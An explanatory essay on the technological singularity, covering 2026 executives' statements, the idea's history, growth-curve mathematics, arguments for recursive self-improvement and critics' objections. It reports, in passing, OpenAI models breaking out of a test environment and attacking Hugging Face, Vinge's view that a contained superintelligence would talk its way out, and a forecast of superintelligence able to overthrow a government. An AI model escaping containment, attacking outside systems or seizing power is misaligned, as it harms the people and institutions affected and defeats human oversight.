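# The technological singularity as a model for interpreting events, and the case that it never happens

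## What the singularity means, and what it is to use it as a model

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which progress, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. For decades, even its supporters expected the event in the future. In 2026, several heads of large technology companies used the word to describe the present, while another dismissed it as a story.

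### The statements of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed the main presentation at Google's developer conference on 19 May by telling the audience that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". On 22 July Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an interview released on the podcast Relentless on 25 July (Morse, 2026, *Sam Altman*). But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips at the centre of the AI boom, had just told the news site Axios that "It is made up that there's going to be a singularity" (quoted in Entrepreneur, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*).

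Journalists had to guess what Altman meant by the singularity, and their guesses differed. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took it to mean AI that surpasses humans. Altman's own account is milder than either. He describes a period that has already begun, during which ordinary life carries on. The Indian Express reported that in the interview he described AI as advancing along an exponential curve on which nobody can pick out a single tipping point. He had written much the same in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he declared humanity "past the event horizon", a term from black hole physics for the boundary beyond which nothing returns. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, noted that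 Altman saw only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" (AI contributing to the research that produces better AI), which he distinguished in that essay from a system that updates its own code with no help.

Hassabis also thinks of the singularity as a period. A few hours after his speech, he told Semafor in an interview published as *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that to him the term "means the era that we're in". According to *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, an account of his public conversation at the conference in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, he doesn't expect the world to wake up to a superintelligence on a particular day. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) within a very few years, and he thinks nobody can predict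 with certainty what society will look like afterwards.

Musk did not define the singularity. He was replying to a post about recent advances in AI, including an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Shivam presents him as endorsing Altman's framing, but Musk's reply came three days before the podcast.

Huang is the most interesting of the four because he calls the singularity made up but accepts much of what others include in it, namely AGI, self-improvement and superintelligence, each under a modest definition. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) reports him suggesting that singularity theorists often want to seem intellectually superior. Six weeks later he announced on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang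 has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) recalls that in March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a benchmark he left out of the September post. Then, on 14 September, he told a conference in Los Angeles that recursive self-improvement need not be mysterious, since it can come from familiar techniques such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. According to Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, a Vietnamese report of the event, he added that superintelligence is already here if judged task by task, for example in driving or protein analysis. Huang sells chips and Altman sells models, so both have a commercial interest in what they say about AI.

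### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in the 1950s, in a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Only Ulam's paraphrase of the conversation is in circulation. He recalled them discussing the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines, and the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), who quoted it in an essay for a NASA symposium, concluded that von Neumann was probably thinking of normal progress.

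The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. The passage he is remembered for doesn't use the word "singularity", and its main claim about the aftermath is that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

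Vinge defined the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said the creation of entities more intelligent than people would cause it. AI was only one possible route. Large computer networks might also "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent through intimate connections with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

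Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, took the idea to a general audience in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and, around 2045, something close to a merger of people and computers. In Good's account, humans instead fall behind the machines.

### Three claims in one word

After this history, the word carries three claims: that change keeps accelerating, that the future becomes unpredictable, and that machine intelligence undergoes runaway growth. People tend to accept or reject them together, but they are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

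Technology can accelerate without producing a singularity. Under Moore's Law, a rule of thumb, the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten estimated that it had held for about fifty years, or 33 doublings, which multiplies capacity roughly ten-billion-fold. Each year's gain was bigger than the last, yet no runaway machine intelligence emerged, and the trend was regular enough for engineers to use in forecasts. Vinge's scenario of a glut of technical riches also has plenty of acceleration but no one smarter than a human.

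Unpredictability can occur without either of the other two. A war or an epidemic can invalidate forecasts even in a year when technology hardly changes. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, the novelist Sterling (2004) looked for earlier events that resembled a singularity and proposed the atomic bomb. It was sudden, it changed the world, and people greeted it as the start of a new era, but it later became one of the world's many tools and problems.

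A runaway of machine intelligence could likewise happen without the rest, at least for a time. Machines might design better machines very quickly inside a few data centres while the world outside was still held back by construction, clinical trials and courts. Sterling remarked on a small version of this in 2004, when computer networks had accelerated wildly and water networks had not. Self-improvement also doesn't have to be fast. One of Felten's readers, Marcelo Lima, understood the singularity as the point where machines overtake people and go on to build ever more intelligent machines, at whatever rate, so on his definition it could proceed rather slowly after it arrived.

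Sorted in this way, the statements of 2026 conflict less than they seem to. Altman asserts acceleration and a weak form of self-improvement. Hassabis adds that the world after AGI is unpredictable. Huang accepts that machines can help improve machines but denies that this leads to catastrophe or transcendence. Altman and Huang flatly contradict each other about the word "singularity", but they disagree much less about what AI systems were doing in the summer of 2026.

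### Four curves that start alike

"Accelerating" is itself loose, since several kinds of growth answer to it and only one of them leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense, a finite date at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. A worked example shows the difference. Suppose that some quantity (the speed of a chip, the score of a model) stands at 100 today and is growing by 10 a year. Four curves fit that starting point equally well:

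| Curve | Formula (t in years) | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Yearly growth rate at year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 + 10t | 120 | 150 | 190 | 5% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 / (1 + 9e^(−t/9)) | 122 | 162 | 232 | 9% |
| Exponential | 100e^(0.1t) | 122 | 165 | 246 | 10% |
| Hyperbola with its pole at year 10 | 1,000 / (10 − t) | 125 | 200 | 1,000 | 100% |

The straight line adds the same amount every year, so its percentage growth falls. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and therefore a constant doubling time, here about seven years. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. The hyperbola in the table takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before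 year 10, the date of the pole.

After two years only 5 points separate the highest curve from the lowest, and a measurement error of a few per cent would hide the gap. By year 5 the hyperbola is clearly above the others. The straight line, the S-curve and the exponential are still close together, and the last two differ by less than 2 per cent. By year 20 the exponential has reached 739 and the S-curve 506, and by year 40 they have reached about 5,460 and 904. But an observer in the first decade has little hope of knowing which of these two curves he is on. Kevin Kenny, another of Felten's readers, remarked that many natural processes that look exponential are really logistic, and that it is nearly impossible to predict the bend from the curve until one has almost reached it.

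An exponential curve has no bend, because its percentage growth rate is the same at every point. This fits Altman's remark that no single moment stands out as the tipping point. The curve also never reaches infinity at a finite date, so it has no singularity, which makes the term an odd name for what he describes.

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so even a hyperbola that fits the data well must stop fitting before it reaches its pole. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence. He also claimed, too strongly, that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath the post that the human population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, later at 0.01, then at 0.1 and then at 1, which is super-exponential growth. Christiano agreed that growth rates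 cannot rise for ever. For him the question was whether they could reach 10 or 100 per cent a year, which he thought most people would call a singularity, infinite or not. Felten was right, too, that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity on any date.

The last column is therefore the useful one for reading a chart of AI progress. Early on, readers can learn more from whether a curve's percentage growth rate is falling, steady or rising than from its level, which tells them little, though noisy data can obscure the growth rate too.

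### The singularity as a model of events

Most people who mention the singularity in conversation use it as a model in the everyday sense, a simplified picture of how things are going, rather than as a curve fitted to data. They use this picture to interpret the news, decide which of it matters, predict what should come next and make plans.

This selection is easy to observe. Semafor's report from the Google conference treated each seemingly incremental feature as a sign of steady progress in AI capability. Seen this way, Gemini Omni, which Google marketed as a way to turn home videos into surreal ones, was a step towards machines that understand the physical world. The same facts about the attack on Hugging Face can be read as a serious security failure that mainly concerns the engineers who must prevent the next one, or as a sign of where AI is heading. Musk evidently read them the second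 way.

A believer expects the next breakthrough to be larger than the last, or to come sooner. In a 2025 essay, Altman was more specific. He expected systems with new scientific insights in 2026 and robots doing physical tasks in the real world in 2027. Belief in the singularity also affects how people plan. The Long Now Foundation introduced Sterling's talk by observing that people who expect the world to become unrecognisable within a few years consider long-term thinking either impossible or irrelevant. Sterling mocked enthusiasts who saw no reason to motivate voters or raise funds because they trusted that progress would follow a smooth line on a graph without their help.

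A model this influential should pass three reasonable tests: it makes predictions, it would look wrong if events went differently, and it helps people make decisions.

Prediction means naming events in advance, preferably with dates. The founders of the idea were more willing to do this than most of their successors. Good's date has passed without an ultraintelligent machine, while Vinge's window stays open until the end of 2030. A correct forecast supports a model, however, only where rival models forecast something else. In the worked example, a believer in the exponential and a believer in the S-curve would both have predicted a little over 160 for year 5, so the result would have supported both equally. "AI will be better next year" is a forecast of that kind. On Vinge's definition, all models fail past a certain point, so this one can predict only what happens before then.

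The statements of 2026 are weakest on whether events could show the model to be wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez observed that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, as Altman holds, people can treat every new capability as another sign that it has arrived. This version is hard to refute because it has no moment of arrival. Vinge's 1993 version was easier to test because he described what people should expect to see if no singularity were coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. Shivam regards recursive self-improvement as a threshold that one can check, since either a system is building its own successor without human direction or it isn't. Altman's "larval version" shows why the check is harder than that. AI can contribute to AI research in any degree, from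 assisting people to working alone, so a fair test has to fix the degree beforehand. Hassabis has proposed training a model on nothing later than 1901 and seeing whether it arrives at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. That test is clear and a system could fail it, but it is a test for AGI, which might come without a singularity.

Whether a model helps people decide is a separate question from whether it is true. Someone choosing a career, or a government planning a power grid, needs to know roughly what will change and when, and they can't learn either from "we are in the singularity". But a model may deserve attention even at quite low odds. A person who gives the singularity one chance in twenty could still sensibly prepare for it, as householders insure against fires they don't expect, provided the model indicates how to prepare. Vinge believed that nobody could prevent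 the singularity, but that people remain free to establish its initial conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and admitted that it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

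## The case that a singularity is coming or has begun

In the case for a singularity, progress sustains itself through Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Good spent only a few sentences on the idea and thought the explosion would unquestionably follow. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

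### Good's argument as premises and a conclusion

By "AI" Chalmers means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as he or she is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Equivalence: AI will exist before long.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will soon follow.
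3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow.
4. Conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

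Chalmers gives two reasons to accept equivalence. The brain appears to be a machine, and engineers can in principle simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to manage it faster. Critics such as John Searle object that a simulated brain might understand nothing. He avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that only acted superintelligent would change the world just as much.

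Whether people can extend human-level AI to greater intelligence depends on how they build the first AI. Although biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, parents can't refine the process to produce geniuses. But with machine learning, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. AI companies have taken that route since 2010, so the premise that AI can be extended looks more plausible now than it did then.

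The argument depends most on amplification, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Suppose that people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can build a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as it exceeds them. The successor can do the same, and so on up to superintelligence. Each step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

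Machines that can improve on themselves will produce an intelligence explosion only if the improvements stay large. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, a multiple that Chalmers offers as an illustration. If every generation adds another 10 per cent, the forty-ninth reaches superintelligence. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 (his example of diminishing returns), the machines keep improving for ever without becoming more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first machine's designers.

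Chalmers mentions two more ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one family of machines, over a hundred or so steps. That is a fair reply to someone who insists that the thesis hold universally, but it leaves open whether such a family exists.

Increasing computer speed could also lead to a singularity. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made this argument in 1985, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made it more briefly in 1996. If computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and computers come to do that work, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after it six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, just as a hyperbola doubles infinitely many times before its pole. Chalmers accepts that physics would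 stop the process at some point, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit, so it could go a long way first.

Chalmers shows that the argument for a singularity doesn't require "intelligence" to be a single quantity, which many people doubt it is. The argument needs some capacity such that having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with still more. Increases in that capacity must also lead to increases in others that people care about. He suggests programming ability as a candidate. Today's believers in a singularity have mostly chosen a related capacity, skill at AI research.

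### Vinge's signs, and why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030, while Chalmers allowed centuries. *The Coming Technological Singularity* also describes signs of its approach. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite, and the long-predicted technological unemployment would finally arrive. Radical ideas would become commonplace within months instead of decades. Vinge said he already saw this happening, but admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he aged. Novelists and artists would find it hard to invent anything stranger than what ordinary technology could do. The idea of the singularity would also become commonplace, but the event might still surprise the researchers who set it off, because they would think they were only adjusting some parameters.

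The idea has become commonplace, but that is weak evidence, since false ideas do too. Vinge's forecast about jobs is a better test because it could easily have failed, and so far it has half come true. The economist Noah Smith observes in his Noahpinion essay *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AI began to take on mathematicians' work before truck drivers' work, which fits Vinge's picture of automation moving up to higher-level jobs. But Smith doesn't expect mass job losses among mathematicians, and he finds no significant disruption to employment overall. Vinge's window for that part of the forecast closes in four years.

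Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws the next one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought governments would press on even if they were all terrified of the result. He also doubted that the machine could be kept locked up, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. A machine bound by strict rules, he thought, would lose to rivals without them.

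This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against an agreement that its rivals also keep. Chalmers counts active prevention among the possible defeaters. Smith takes a middle position in a later essay on Noahpinion. He thinks sufficiently frightened people could slow AI down but not halt it, and that halving the pace might only move an explosion from 2032 to 2037. Some who expect the event soonest are less fatalistic than either Smith or Vinge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, as calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, a request that would have little point if Vinge were right.

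### Automate the researchers first

The current version of the argument begins with a laboratory that automates AI research, makes many copies of the automated researcher, and has them develop their own successors. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, predicted in February 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from a few thousand workers to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them software.

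Numbers on that scale would matter even if the copies never became cleverer than good human researchers. The blog post *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* points out that if cognitive labour tripled every year, a rate the post puts far below current trends, it would grow nearly 60,000-fold in a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, holds that AI able to stand in for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in ten years. This version of the case depends less on the proportionality thesis, because it relies on more researchers rather than cleverer ones. It does assume that there is enough useful work for a hundred thousand researchers.

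In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published *Automating AI Research* (2026) in his newsletter, Import AI. He reported that leading models in 2022 could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and that by 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours. He noted that much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a few hours, so models can already take on parts of it. Somebody still has to decide how to divide the work into tasks, and that may be the difficult part of the job.

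The fullest recent statement of this case comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that mathematics changed his mind. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any high-school competition problem in 2024, and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI says its model then took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers, so a model can practise on thousands of problems and learn from each. Patel believes that AI research has the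 same property.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel answers that the models got this far without either ability, and that AI research needs those abilities less. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI laboratories want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and hardly mind if nobody knows why they work. AI's abundant patience and wide reading are therefore more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

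His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, maintains that they could have invented it two years earlier, because several of them already knew its main ingredient, a technique called attention. The example is suggestive, but it looks stronger in hindsight because we know which combination of known ideas worked. An automated researcher in 2015 would have needed computing time to distinguish that combination from all the ones that didn't.

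If AI does match the best human researchers, each automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a person, Patel estimates in a passage that Noahpinion quotes. He reasons that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and can work around the clock. (Ten times the speed for 168 hours instead of 40 gives 42 times the work, so his figure is about right.) Vinge called a human-level mind running at high speed "weak" superhumanity, and questioned whether a dog's mind sped up to live a thousand years of dog life would gain any human insight. Patel's argument withstands this objection only if AI research rewards persistence over insight, which is why the comparison with mathematics matters so much to him.

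Critics challenged that comparison. Cindy Wu argued that somebody has to define a measure of progress before a machine can improve on it, and that turning a vague aim into a measure that can't be gamed is most of the work of building AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it can work out general relativity from texts written no later than 1700. Advances on narrow measures also tend to help with other tasks. Researchers built the transformer to translate languages, for example, and it also proved good at generating images.

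One of Patel's own examples fits both his argument and Wu's objection. He says GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did, and can solve a Millennium Prize problem, but can't do his video editor's job. The general improvement fits Patel's argument, while the editor's job fits Wu's objection that ordinary work can stay out of reach even as measurable scores soar. Patel expects automated research to close such gaps by making as much progress in one year as was made in the more than six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. As early evidence, he cites the evaluation organisation METR, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that AI was probably responsible for most of a recent acceleration there.

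### A singularity that nobody notices

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman keeps most of the mechanism of an intelligence explosion but expects people to live through it fairly calmly. In his account, AI helps researchers build better AI, the revenue pays for more data centres, and robots eventually build more robots and data centres. He argues that the rate of progress will change if people can do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. He still expects people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes. He thinks each wonder soon becomes routine, and that progress always looks steep ahead and flat behind.

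Some observers think superintelligence has already arrived. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes in the earlier of his two essays, said most people had missed it because "it turned out to be kind of incremental". Smith agrees that machines are now smarter than humans, and he sees people driving to work and collecting their pay much as before.

The sameness of daily life seems the obvious evidence against a singularity that has no moment of arrival. A believer's best reply is that people judge change poorly because they get used to it. Smith himself points out that in three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and that people don't count this as an explosion. Ruxandra Teslo, another writer he quotes, met someone at a conference who said that today's AI would have astonished him a few years ago. If people do adapt this way, their feelings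 prove little either way, and one should look at the records.

The reply is a good one, and it gives critics a way to test the claim, because the record may not match it. Altman's remark about research implies that yearly progress should increase as AI does more of the work. If AI's share of the work keeps rising for several years and yearly progress stays the same, the loop isn't doing what he says it does. His phrase "past the event horizon" can also be tested. It suits a change that people don't feel, since someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, but it also implies that they can't turn back. If governments or companies stop the development of more capable AI and keep it stopped, then people were not past the event horizon in 2025.

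Teslo's acquaintance also said that if he had foreseen today's AI, he would have expected the world to look far more transformed by now. Getting used to change can't explain that, since he was comparing the world with his own earlier expectations. Teslo blames bottlenecks in government and elsewhere. She may well be right, but a believer in the singularity who gives that answer should also say how long the bottlenecks will last, because otherwise it could explain a lack of transformation in any year.

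### What should happen next

Several people who hold this view have given dates. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate for the coming year. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical AI researcher. Clark cites a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

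| Deadline | What should have happened | Forecaster and confidence | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | AI does tasks that take a person about 100 hours | Cotra: not unreasonable to expect | Import AI |
| November 2027 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Christiano: 1 in 3 | Mowshowitz |
| End of 2027 | AI that can take over AI research | AI Futures Project: likely | *Quickly, There’s No Time* |
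| End of 2027 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project: 35–65% | *Quickly, There’s No Time* |
| End of 2028 | An intelligence explosion, with AI more competent than any human expert | Kokotajlo: over 50%; Erdil: about 20% | Patel |
| 2030 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | Patel: expects it | Patel |
| End of 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Vinge: surprised if it comes later | Vinge |

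Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If there is a pause, we can infer little from a missed date about whether their reasoning was sound.

Some advances in AI wouldn't support the forecasters who expect an explosion. Erdil doubts there will be one, and his median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those achievements therefore can't help to establish that an explosion is coming. Progress in AI research is a better test. If the forecasters who expect an explosion by the end of 2028 are right, a leading laboratory should be able to stop using people to write code and choose experiments by the end of 2027 without slowing down. Over the following year, its models should improve by about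 as much as they did between 2020 and 2026. If people are still choosing the experiments at the end of 2028, and the models have improved no faster in 2027 and 2028 than they used to, these forecasters will have been wrong at least about the timing, though Patel's and Vinge's forecasts will have two more years to run.

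## The case that no singularity will come

A missed deadline would show only that a forecaster was too early, but some critics reject the forecast whatever its date. Their objections need separate answers, and most deny less than one might expect. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. Others doubt that machines can surpass human intelligence, or that comparing the two makes sense. Still others say only that nobody has given a good reason to expect runaway growth.

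### Whether machines can surpass people

Before Good proposed an intelligence explosion, the British mathematician Alan Turing had considered nine objections to thinking machines, including that machines are not conscious and cannot be creative. Walsh notes that any of these objections, if sound, would also count against a singularity. The objection about consciousness matters little if one judges intelligence by behaviour, as Chalmers does. The objection about creativity is weaker now that models have solved problems Erdős left open, though Ord can still reply that they have yet to start a new field.

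In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, the date Kurzweil had given for the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that faster hardware is not enough without the right software, which people could get only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045, largely because of what he called the "complexity brake", meaning that the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Kling, quotes Allen and Greaves's comparison of the brain with a computer. A computer has billions of identical transistors, they write, but evolution has refined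 every neural circuit individually, so the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had borrowed his book's title, apparently without reading the book. His main answer to the complexity brake was that the genome holds far too little information to specify every circuit separately, so the brain must repeat a limited number of designs many times. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen had already argued that even a good scan is useless without knowing how the scanned parts behave.

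AI companies have since bypassed the dispute by building from scratch. They trained large neural networks on text, and later on problems with checkable answers, without any detailed theory of the brain, and they still understand the finished models poorly. The results of 2025 and 2026 have therefore badly weakened Allen's case that progress must wait for understanding. He may still be right about the date, since 2045 is nineteen years away, but AI Impacts complained that he gave too little evidence about rates of progress for anyone to judge.

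The complexity brake may still apply to the sciences that people hope AI will speed up. Kling thought it applied to cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world also seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both readers have a point, and the Olympiad medals and solved Erdős problems don't support either side, because mathematicians don't need to collect evidence from living tissue.

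A more radical objection is that it makes no sense to say machines will "surpass" humans. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. People learn continuously by acting in the world, and their goals come from having a body that must eat and sleep. A language model has no body and no needs, but it has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It beats nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at things any child can do. The writer Kevin Kelly likewise compares intelligences to symphonies, which differ in pitch and tempo as well as loudness.

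If they are right, Chalmers's definition of superintelligence has a serious problem, because there is no scale on which a machine could be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a mouse. But as Chalmers pointed out, the runaway requires only one suitable ability, and a system that can't tie a shoelace might be good at AI research. The objection therefore casts little doubt on the claim that machines will design better machines, but more on the claim that machines that do so will soon be better than people at everything. Recent results haven't undermined the objection, because although models have improved at many tasks at once, they remain uneven, as Patel's example of his video editor shows.

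### Superhuman machines without a runaway

Walsh defines "singularity" more narrowly than Vinge did, as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. He admits that whether growth is exponential depends on how one measures intelligence, since exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. He assumes that some reasonable scale exists and asks whether intelligence would grow exponentially on it.

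Walsh's first reason for doubt adapts Vinge's remark about the dog. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In people, intelligence depends on years of experience and training as well as speed, and a higher clock speed may not replace them. Patel answers that AI research rewards persistence, but that covers only part of the work, because extra time multiplies an ability that a system already has. The dog has no chess ability, so Walsh's argument still holds for any part of AI research that models can't yet do at all. If Ord is right, choosing which questions are worth asking is one such part.

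Walsh also sees nothing special about the human level. He places human intelligence on a spectrum that includes the cockroach and the mouse, and notes that people who expect runaway improvement once machines pass the human level rarely say whether they mean the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. He adds that Copernicus and Darwin should have taught us not to think ourselves special. Believers reply that humans are special in one relevant way, because they are the only animals able to design new intelligence. RobertM, a forum commenter responding to *Summary* (Harris, 2024), which condensed another critic's paper, went further. He argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, because their talent for science is a by-product of abilities such as using tools and understanding one another.

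Walsh had considered the believers' reply and argued that it assumes its conclusion. People may be clever enough to build a superhuman machine that is still not clever enough to start a runaway. This is correct, but it removes only a reason to expect the runaway to begin at the human level. Walsh concedes that there could be a tipping point somewhere else.

He puts more weight on the difference between doing a task well and improving one's own ability to do it. When he wrote, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had transformed speech recognition, but a network that recognised speech better was no better at inventing learning algorithms. People still had to invent those, which was slow work. People are not very good at improving themselves either. They learn a new skill far more easily than they learn how to learn, and raw scores on intelligence tests have risen only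 slowly over a century.

This argument has weakened more than any of Walsh's others since 2016. He was writing about systems that each did one thing, whereas today's models write code and run experiments, so working on learning algorithms is now one of their tasks. METR's finding about the recent acceleration at Anthropic is the sort of evidence he said was missing. People still direct the work, so some of the distinction remains, but machines now do work on both sides of it.

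Riemer and Peter defend a version of it that is still true. Once a model's training ends, its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) are fixed. The model that broke into Hugging Face had the same weights afterwards and had learned nothing from the attack. To make a smarter one, a company needs another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. Models help by generating training data or improving the software around them, but people always start the process. This is a fair reply to Altman if a singularity requires machines that exceed people and improve themselves, which is how Riemer and Peter read Vinge. It is a weaker argument about the future, because Good's ultraintelligent machine builds another machine, and a model with fixed weights that could design and train its successor would fit his description.

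Intelligence may also have limits. No machine can send a signal faster than light or predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Walsh suspects that complex systems have less obvious limits too, and mentions Dunbar's number, a cap of 100 to 250 on the stable relationships a person can maintain, which researchers inferred from brain size and group size in primates. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is either near such a limit or far below it. Programs such as AlphaZero showed that, in chess and Go at least, human play was far below the limit. If the limit on intelligence is well above us, runaway growth could still happen before reaching it, so believers in the singularity can accept that limits exist without conceding much.

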